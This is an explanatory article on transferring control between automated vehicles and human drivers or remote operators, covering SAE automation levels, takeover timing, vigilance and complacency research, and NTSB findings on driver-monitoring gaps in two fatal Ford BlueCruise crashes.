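# Handing control between autonomous systems and human operators: inattention, communication failures and confusion during intervention

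## What happens when a machine hands control to a person?

A handover is any transfer of control between an automated system and a person, in either direction. Handovers are needed because almost every vehicle or robot that runs by itself does so only within limits. A car may steer itself only on motorways in fair weather, and a robotaxi that serves a whole city may still stop at a fallen tree. Beyond those limits, a person, who may be in the driver's seat or at a desk in another state, has to take over or at least give advice. The transfer is hard because it tends to come when the driving is hardest, and the person has often had nothing to do until then.

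### The places a person can occupy

What a person must do in a handover depends on their role just before it. The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard maintained by the engineering association SAE International. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts automation features into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handovers.

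At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The driver has to notice when the automation is about to make a mistake and correct it at once, whether or not a warning sounds. This duty is the same however much the car can do. Mercedes has a new system that can drive from starting point to destination through city streets, but the company classes it as Level 2, so the driver must pay attention and keep hands on the wheel (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

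At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. From this level upward, engineers call the hardware and software that do the whole driving task an automated driving system. The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback driver, who may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal that the driver must resume control. General Motors is preparing such a system, which Walford (2026) describes as "eyes-off" in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. SAE International illustrates the difference between being ready and watching with a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. The fallback driver must also be ready to react without a request, for example if a tire bursts and the car pulls to one side.

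At Level 4, driverless operation, the vehicle drives within set limits and must be able to stop safely without human help. Everyone inside is a passenger with no duty to drive, including anyone sitting behind a steering wheel. The system may offer that passenger control as the vehicle nears its limits. SAE International does not count this offer as a takeover request, because the vehicle must stop safely even if the passenger sleeps through it.

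A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, and a minimal risk maneuver is the maneuver that gets it there. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot. At Level 3, the person is responsible for reaching this condition. Some Level 3 cars can reach it on their own when there is an empty shoulder, but a system that needs the driver even occasionally is still Level 3.

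Other operators work remotely, either driving the vehicle or assisting it. Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle over a data link in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and the remote person gives it an answer or advice, for instance that the object in the lane is an empty bag, or that a certain path leads around the roadworks. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of technology companies, makes the same distinction in its *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (AVSC, 2023), which describes assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

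A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows this division of labor. An empty Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph when its automated system braked for a nine-year-old who had hurried out between stopped cars. The car struck the child, who escaped with minor injuries. After the collision, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

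The distinction between driving a car remotely and assisting it is disputed. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) describes a remote assistant in San Francisco who told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, and a mishap with crossing traffic followed. Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, asks what the assistant was doing if not driving. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* instead distinguishes roles by who has to notice the trouble. A person who must notice it and step in is a supervisor. A person whom the machine contacts for a decision need not watch in between, but is responsible for that decision. This distinction is more useful for handovers because the two roles fail differently. A supervisor fails mostly by not looking, while a decision-maker fails mostly by misjudging a scene they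 joined halfway through.

Koopman's scheme also covers robots, which J3016 leaves out because it deals only with motor vehicles on roads. A robot's operator may guide it with hand controls, stand by with an emergency stop button, or answer its occasional queries, and one person may do all three in a shift. The operator's role in an incident therefore has to be judged by what they were doing when the trouble began, more than by their job title.

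An SAE level describes the role the designers intended for the person, whatever that person actually does. A fallback driver who has fallen asleep is still the fallback driver, and the design still relies on them to respond to a request to take over. Each level applies to a feature rather than to the whole car. One car may offer Level 2 on the open highway, Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 4 for parking, so the driver's duties can change several times in a trip while the seat and the steering wheel stay the same.

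Legislators have added their own titles, which are inconsistent. Florida's traffic code treats the engaged automated driving system as the operator, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, whereas the UN's rules for such systems define a driver as a human. A UN forum approved those rules in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind.

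### One handover, step by step

A Level 3 car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway may have to hand control to a driver who is watching a film, because roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings its system depends on. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and sets out the sequence as a timeline. Each stage can go wrong in a different way.

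The system must first detect that it has reached its limit, or it won't request that the person take over. It may bridge a short gap in the lane markings by using its map or following the car in front, so only a longer gap will trigger a request. Koopman puts detecting limits first among the problems that robotaxi makers must solve, and cites two companies whose cars drove into freshly poured concrete because the markings around it were too unlike the training data. With partial automation, the person has to detect the limit, so inattention is already a problem at this stage.

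Once the system detects the limit, it issues the takeover request and keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to continue for "at least several seconds" but gives no more exact figure. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the driver must be in control. If the person is remote, a bad connection can delay the request, which leaves less time to take over. After a lost link (the loss of the data connection between the remote person and the machine), the request does not arrive at all.

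The driver now has to stop watching the film and look up. Liang and colleagues describe a lag while the old task and the road compete for the driver's attention. Inattention therefore delays a fallback driver's response, even though the design permits it.

After looking up, the driver must still rebuild situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. Confusion at this stage is often mode confusion, a false belief about what the automation is doing or who is in control. A driver who thinks the car is still steering may see roadworks ahead and still drift into them. A remote operator has less information, since the link may carry no directional sound or feel of the road, and the video may be poor at night.

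The driver then has to decide whether to brake, change lanes or drive on, and may hesitate. Some hesitation is reasonable, because the driver is still working out what the request was about. A request that comes long before any visible danger can also look like a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may then not respond at all.

Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first deliberate control action. Researchers generally count that action from when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10 percent. Putting hands on the wheel does not count, because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between scenarios and so probably measures reflex more than readiness. For a remote driver, latency adds to the total by delaying both the display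 of events at the vehicle and the effect of the driver's commands.

Takeover time is measured only up to that point, but the handover isn't complete until the driver has stabilized the vehicle's speed and lane position. Drivers who had too little time tend to over-react, and at motorway speed an over-reaction can be worse than the problem that prompted the request.

At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 m every second, or about 306 m in 10 seconds. In a 2019 analysis of 520 takeover cases that Liang and colleagues cite, the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, or 83 m at this speed. Subtracting that from the 10-second time budget leaves 7.28 seconds, which the review calls the takeover buffer. The longest mean in the same analysis was 19.79 seconds, or 605 m, so a driver that slow would reach the roadworks before braking.

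If a stationary truck is at the 306 m mark, firm braking at 6 m/s² from 110 km/h takes v²/2a = 30.6²/12, or about 78 m. The driver therefore has a time budget of about 7.5 seconds, rather than the full ten, to start braking after the request. The car can gain some room by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it loses 1 m/s every second, it covers 256 m in the ten seconds instead of 306 m, and its speed falls to 74 km/h.

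### Planned, sudden and in the other direction

The roadworks were a fairly easy case. In a planned handover, the limit, such as a motorway exit, is on the map, so the system can give notice well ahead. A sudden handover follows a sensor failure or a crash just in front. Koopman thinks that 10 seconds may be enough for a driver who only has to keep going straight on an empty highway, but that a driver who faces a real emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute. These figures are an engineer's judgment, not measurements. At 110 km/h, a car travels 1.4 to 1.8 km in 45 to 60 seconds. A system can give that much warning before an exit, but not before a truck that has just jackknifed. If Koopman is even roughly right, a takeover request can't come early enough in the worst cases, and the vehicle has to get through the first seconds alone. Driverless vehicles work this way, making themselves stable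 before a person helps.

Many handovers start with the person. For example, a supervising driver who sees the car edge toward a barrier turns the wheel without a request from the system. This is an override, a human input that cancels or changes what the automation is doing. Unlike in a handover the system requests, the driver has already looked, understood and decided before the system receives any signal. Under J3016, Level 2 and Level 3 systems release control immediately, whereas a Level 4 system may keep control until it is out of a tight curve. An override can also be accidental, such as when a knee presses against the wheel, and the person may then have control without knowing it.

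Control also passes from person to machine. The driver checks that the vehicle is ready and switches the system on, and an automated driving system should accept control only within the conditions it was designed for. The danger is that the driver presses the button and lets go when the system hasn't switched on. A remote operator who has steered a stranded robotaxi out of trouble must also return control to it, and the operator and the vehicle must treat the transfer as happening at the same moment.

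In late 2026 the person behind the wheel of a private car is usually a supervising driver, because carmakers have withdrawn Level 3 models and several successors have not yet arrived. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that General Motors will introduce Level 3 with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen is testing its Level 3 system in Hefei. Driverless robotaxis already carry the public, with remote assistants on call. Walford describes fleets growing on three continents and a service that recently opened on the Las Vegas Strip.

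## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

Supervising a car that drives itself well is mostly waiting. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the driver's job with Tesla's FSD Supervised. The driver picks a destination, starts the system and watches the road, ready to take control instantly, while the car steers, brakes, picks lanes and handles intersections for the whole trip. On most trips the driver never has to take over. People are poor at this kind of work for several reasons, most of which psychologists had found before anyone could buy a car that steers itself.

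### Rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his "Clock Test", in which a 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or on about 1 percent of its movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

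In Mackworth's two-hour test, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring. Later experiments confirmed this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, and found that at least half of it occurs within the first 15 minutes. A break fully restored performance in Mackworth's test. A telephone message urging the participant to try harder also did so for a while, which suggests that the cause was not simply fatigue. Warning participants to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference.

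Psychologists still disagree about what changes in the observer. In signal detection theory, the observer may become less sensitive, meaning less able to tell a skip from an ordinary step, or may adopt a stricter criterion and want more evidence before reporting anything. Researchers measure sensitivity as d′, the difference between the average impressions made by signals and non-signals, divided by the spread of those impressions. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms along with correct detections, which helps researchers tell it from a loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that a stricter criterion often explains the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, adds that observers may stop attending for part of the watch because they look away or daydream. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined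 with lower sensitivity.

A driver with a stricter criterion would see the car drifting but wait longer before deciding that something was wrong, while a driver who had stopped paying attention would not see the drift.

Mackworth's half hour doesn't predict when a driver's attention will decline, however, because his clock task was extremely dull and a road offers much more to look at. Some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed signals throughout.

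### Steady automation and competing tasks

Most of Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people other work to do. Forty participants each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel manually while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed low, stayed high or alternated between the two every 10 minutes.

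After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so complacency seems to depend on having something else to do. A person with three jobs can neglect the one that a machine appears to be handling without any bad consequences until the machine fails.

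In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Drivers supervising partial automation should find it easier to stay attentive if supervising is their only job, but their hands and feet are free, so they can take up a second task, such as using a phone or touchscreen.

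### Out of the loop

Even a driver who looks up in time may not understand what is happening. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in taking over a task they have not been doing themselves. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and the amount of control left to the person varied. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Participants were more aware of the situation at intermediate levels of automation.

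Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out how the information fits together, while someone watching a program choose can see the same information without using it. Unlike a decline in vigilance, this shift can affect even a person who never looks away from the screen.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining tasks included taking over in an emergency, which requires more skill than routine control. But manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may have only a novice's skill when taking over. An operator also needs time to understand the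 plant's current state, and manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. A driver supervising an automated car may have only seconds to understand what is happening on the road.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge wrote that making operators keep a log is no remedy, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also saw an irony in that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

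Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's experiments. Bainbridge cited Mackworth to claim that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", which is an overstatement. Mackworth's participants became 10 percent less accurate, which is serious when lives depend on the result, but they still detected many of the signals.

### Does a more reliable machine make a worse monitor?

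In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley generalized these concerns into the "automation conundrum": as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, its operators lose situation awareness and become less likely to take over successfully. The evidence that added autonomy has this effect is better than the evidence that greater reliability does.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, tested the first claim. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and correlated that ranking with human performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The correlation with situation awareness was −0.29,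 though four of the 11 relevant experiments found no effect and two found the opposite.

The trade-off was much steeper in experiments that compared machines that only analyze information with machines that also choose the action, where the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. A partially automated car is well past the boundary between analyzing and choosing, since it chooses how to steer and brake and also carries out those actions.

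Most of these experiments tested students, and the tasks were simplified. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex work, where systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. Field studies of drivers are therefore a better guide to what happens in cars.

The claim about reliability has weaker support. Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with varying reliability, and their constant condition included automation whose reliability was always low. Their result suggests that people relax when a machine's behavior is steady, whether or not it is reliable. In practice the two often go together, because a car that almost never errs rarely surprises its driver.

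Even if a more reliable car makes its driver less attentive, it may still be safer. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of them. That leaves one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the car's mistakes to one every 1,000 miles. If the driver now misses 5 percent of them, uncorrected mistakes fall to one per 20,000 miles, but if the driver misses 20 percent, they rise to one per 5,000. Making the car ten times more reliable increases uncorrected mistakes only if the driver becomes more than ten times as likely to miss each one. These numbers are invented, and the laboratory experiments do not provide real ones for cars.

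### What drivers do on the road

Drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. The shift of gaze away from the road had an effect size of 0.51 (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The pooled studies showed no sign that journals' preference for positive results had inflated this figure.

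The evidence on side tasks such as texting was less consistent. Simulator studies showed a large increase (0.76), but from only three samples. On real roads the increase was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Vasta and Biondi also found no overall difference in mental workload, which counts against the simple explanation that drivers stop paying attention because supervising is easier than driving. Drivers may also have behaved better than usual, since an experimenter was in the vehicle in every study but one.

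Individual studies disagree about glances too. Gaspar and Carney (2019), whose results Vasta and Biondi include, found that drivers looked at the touchscreen for slightly longer at a time with automation on, but did not spend more time looking away in total. The length of each glance matters in its own right, because looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

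In a 2021 trial, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also filmed volunteers who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

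*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers. In two groups, distraction and hands-off driving with Pilot Assist became more likely in the second fortnight. The third group hardly changed, because its members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The car's software differed between groups, but Reagan could not say whether that explained the pattern. The groups were so small that a few individuals could also account for it. Still, the third group suggests that some people stop watching without first seeing a long run of good performance.

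Tesla drivers behave similarly. Morando and colleagues (2021) used MIT's recordings to compare where drivers looked just before and just after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation system. The drivers looked at the road less while Autopilot was on. In a simulator experiment, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants checked the speedometer less and looked at a tablet more often during automated driving.

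### Wandering minds and deliberate misuse

A daydreaming driver fails to supervise just as a texting driver does, but daydreaming is usually unintended, and the driver may not notice it. Researchers in the field trials also mostly miss it, because they code video of eyes and hands and will count a driver who stares ahead while thinking about work as attentive. There is therefore probably more inattention than the trials suggest. Telling people to concentrate may not help much, since warnings did nothing for Mackworth's participants.

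Drivers who text choose to do so, and they learn when they can get away with it. IIHS and MIT gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS reports that many of them quickly worked out the timing of Autopilot's attention reminders. IIHS's president, David Harkey, commented that if the system trains drivers to nudge the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. Deliberate distraction can be dangerous. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the driver in one of two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system was distracted by the infotainment system.

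A system's design may affect how willing drivers are to stay involved. Some systems switch off whenever the driver steers, while others, including Ford's and Nissan's, stay on through small corrections within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed this shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would go on driving hands-free where most people would feel uneasy. Repeatedly switching a system back on is a nuisance, which may discourage drivers from intervening. But the survey relied on drivers' own answers, and cautious drivers may have chosen different cars.

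Nobody has a good count of how often misuse of driver assistance causes crashes. A survey in Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) ranks it among the biggest dangers on the road, but a survey measures opinion. Police records are a poor check. When IIHS compared them with data from safe-driving apps, the apps showed phone use in the 30 seconds before impact in 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes, while police had recorded it in less than 1 percent. The comparison covered drivers in general, with or without automation, and the app figures include phones that were only unlocked for navigation.

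### Evidence that drivers keep watching

Fridman and colleagues at MIT (2019) reached a more favorable conclusion about Tesla owners. They examined thousands of cases where drivers took back control from Autopilot, many of them in difficult situations, and reported that the drivers had maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed trouble and dealt with it, wherever they had been looking beforehand. This standard is reasonable because a glance away does no harm if it ends in time.

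However, the participants were early owners of an unusual car, they knew cameras were recording them, and Autopilot then needed correcting often. Frequent errors give drivers practice and a reason to watch, so the result may not apply to a system that needs help once a month. The sample was also too small to show very rare failures. MIT's wider project had covered about 511,000 miles with 122 participants, so drivers could miss one critical event every million miles without the study recording it.

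A much larger collection of takeovers has the same limitation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of partially automated cars. They excluded planned maneuvers such as turns, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system switched off. This is partly because the driver's input often switches the system off.

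The way the car was approaching the vehicle ahead gives better evidence of attention. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap more aggressively than the model predicted a person would, so many of them must have been watching the gap. But the data omit drivers who should have taken over but did not, and those cases matter most for safety.

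Crash rates avoid this problem because they include the drivers who failed to act. Cicchino (2024), at IIHS, found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. The system's steadier driving may make up for the driver's inattention, or the system may have little effect on either. The finding doesn't support the idea that a person and a partly automated car together are safer than an attentive driver with good emergency braking.

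### Google's employee trial

More than a decade ago, Google had to decide whether to rely on drivers to supervise its self-driving cars. According to its 2015 account, it began lending self-driving Lexus cars to employees in late 2012 for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers promised to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were filming them. One of them still turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop that could charge a phone.

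John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that other employees had put on makeup and that one had fallen asleep. Krafcik said the company decided within days of the nap to work only on cars that would never need the person inside to take over.

Google's own statements therefore match the popular story that it gave up on driver handover after this trial. The company has not published how many volunteers behaved this way or how often, and as a developer of driverless cars it has a commercial reason to tell the story. Still, the later IIHS trials recorded similar behavior in ordinary drivers, and Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat.

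## Can a car tell whether its driver is paying attention?

A car can judge only indirectly whether its driver is paying attention. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to measure outward signs of attention, such as force on the steering wheel and the direction of the eyes, and issues warnings based on them. A driver can show these signs without paying attention to the road, and two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved drivers whose cars had classed them as attentive.

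### Hands, eyes and timers

The older method relies on a torque sensor in the steering. A person holding the wheel usually applies a slight turning force, and the car warns the driver if it detects none for a set time. In the version of Ford's BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first warning appears after 15 seconds. The sensor can't distinguish a careful driver from one who is holding the wheel while watching a film, or from a weight hung on the rim. The automation can also stay on for long stretches while the sensor detects little force. According to the NTSB, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, and detected force from the driver for 25 seconds of that time.

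A camera gives more direct evidence. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, it sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the central touchscreen, a side window or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windshield zone. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or 2.6 inches at the lower edge of that zone.

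Once the driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the Mach-E shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the car shows only the visual warning at first and sounds the chime 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally it brakes, either to 10 km/h or, if it can't detect the lane lines, to a complete stop. Some manufacturers also lock out drivers who keep ignoring warnings, so they can't switch the automation back on for the rest of the trip.

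In the Mach-E, any look at the windshield that lasts at least 0.2 seconds normally sets the timer back to zero.

### San Antonio: a timer that kept starting again

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph with its hands-free BlueCruise system on. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered before hitting the Honda, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit.

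The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen it in time to change lanes. The Ford's driver, who was following directions on the central screen to a charging station, told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The car was poorly equipped to make up for this lapse. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not recognize a hazard.

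The monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the last 5 seconds. The table shows Ford's timer alongside a running total of time spent looking away. Timing for the first glance starts with the recording, although the glance may have begun earlier.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Length of glance | Ford's timer at the end | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
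| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds. (An earlier passage of the investigation report gives the total time looking at the road as 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest single look.) Ford's timer never got past 1.6 seconds, so the car gave no alert in that period and classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for just under 5 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 percent of the time looking away without ever getting a warning.

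Looks this short are rarely enough to recognize a stopped car. NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard that appeared when they looked up. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

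### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise on was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one of whom was standing in the road and the other getting out of a car. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

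The Ford's driver had been drinking, and NTSB estimates a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, compared with a legal limit of 0.08. Speed also mattered because the curve and crest of the road allowed a view of the Elantra for only about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the posted limit. A car that swerved around the stopped vehicles just beforehand may have blocked some of that view.

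The monitoring system recorded the driver's eyes on the windshield throughout the last 5 seconds before this crash and rated the driver attentive with high confidence. But it also saved one photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, which shows the driver facing forward with a thumb wrapped around a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators thought the object was probably a phone, and in November 2024 they tested whether the system would detect one there. In a parked Mach-E at a Ford site, a volunteer copied the driver's position and looked in turn at marks on the windshield, marks just below it, the top of the steering wheel, and a phone held first sideways and then upright. The system correctly classed a look at the top of the bare wheel as a look at the instruments, but it classed a look at the phone, in either position, as "Front Windshield".

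The camera on the steering column faces the driver and estimates the direction of their gaze, but not how far away they are looking. It therefore can't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in line with the road. It also can't see the phone itself, because the space between the top of the wheel and the windshield is outside its view.

The test used one volunteer, who was 3 inches taller than the driver. The test shows that the system would have let the driver use a phone this way without a warning, but not that the driver was doing so. Phone records list no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

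### What the rules require

Both cars would have fallen short of the current European tests. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes. Its protocol calls for a warning after the driver looks away for 3 seconds, whereas Ford allowed 5. It also calls for a warning when shorter glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks back at the road for 2 seconds. The system must also detect phone use, including when the driver holds the phone near the top of the steering wheel.

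It is less clear that these rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The 4 seconds in the table are too few to reach the 10-second threshold by themselves. But the driver had already received two alerts, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least 5 seconds. NTSB adds these glances to the 4 seconds and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is a slight overestimate, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert happened before those 30 seconds began. The two long glances add up to at least 10 seconds within a 30-second span. If the driver never looked at the road for as long as 2 seconds between them, Euro NCAP's rule would have required a warning no later than 8 seconds before impact, when Ford's second alert sounded anyway. The 3-second limit would have triggered that alert at least 2 seconds sooner,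 or about 67 meters earlier.

IIHS has rated the safeguards on partial automation since 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat it. The ratings are voluntary, and the tests don't reveal every weakness. Both IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favorably compared with its competitors.

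European law now requires some driver monitoring in every new car, with or without automation. Distraction warnings became mandatory for new models in 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. This made cameras and sensors in the cabin "a critical requirement" (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). Under UN Regulation 171, which applies in countries that use the UN's vehicle rules, Level 2 systems must monitor the driver and escalate warnings to be approved.

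The United States does not apply the UN rules and has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, to develop one with SAE International and then make it compulsory. According to NHTSA, SAE International showed little interest. NHTSA has continued its research alone and presented early results in November 2025. Europe's camera requirement and the US proposal to drop the steering-wheel rule concern different vehicles, although *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) calls them "two opposite safety bets". The US proposal covers cars that have no driver for a camera to watch, and it does nothing for people who supervise a Level 2 car.

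### Recommendations and Ford's response

In letters dated April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation. The systems would have to warn drivers about short glances away from the road that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. In a separate letter, NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit speeding. Drivers of the crashed model could set the speed-limiting cruise control as much as 20 mph above the posted limit or leave it off.

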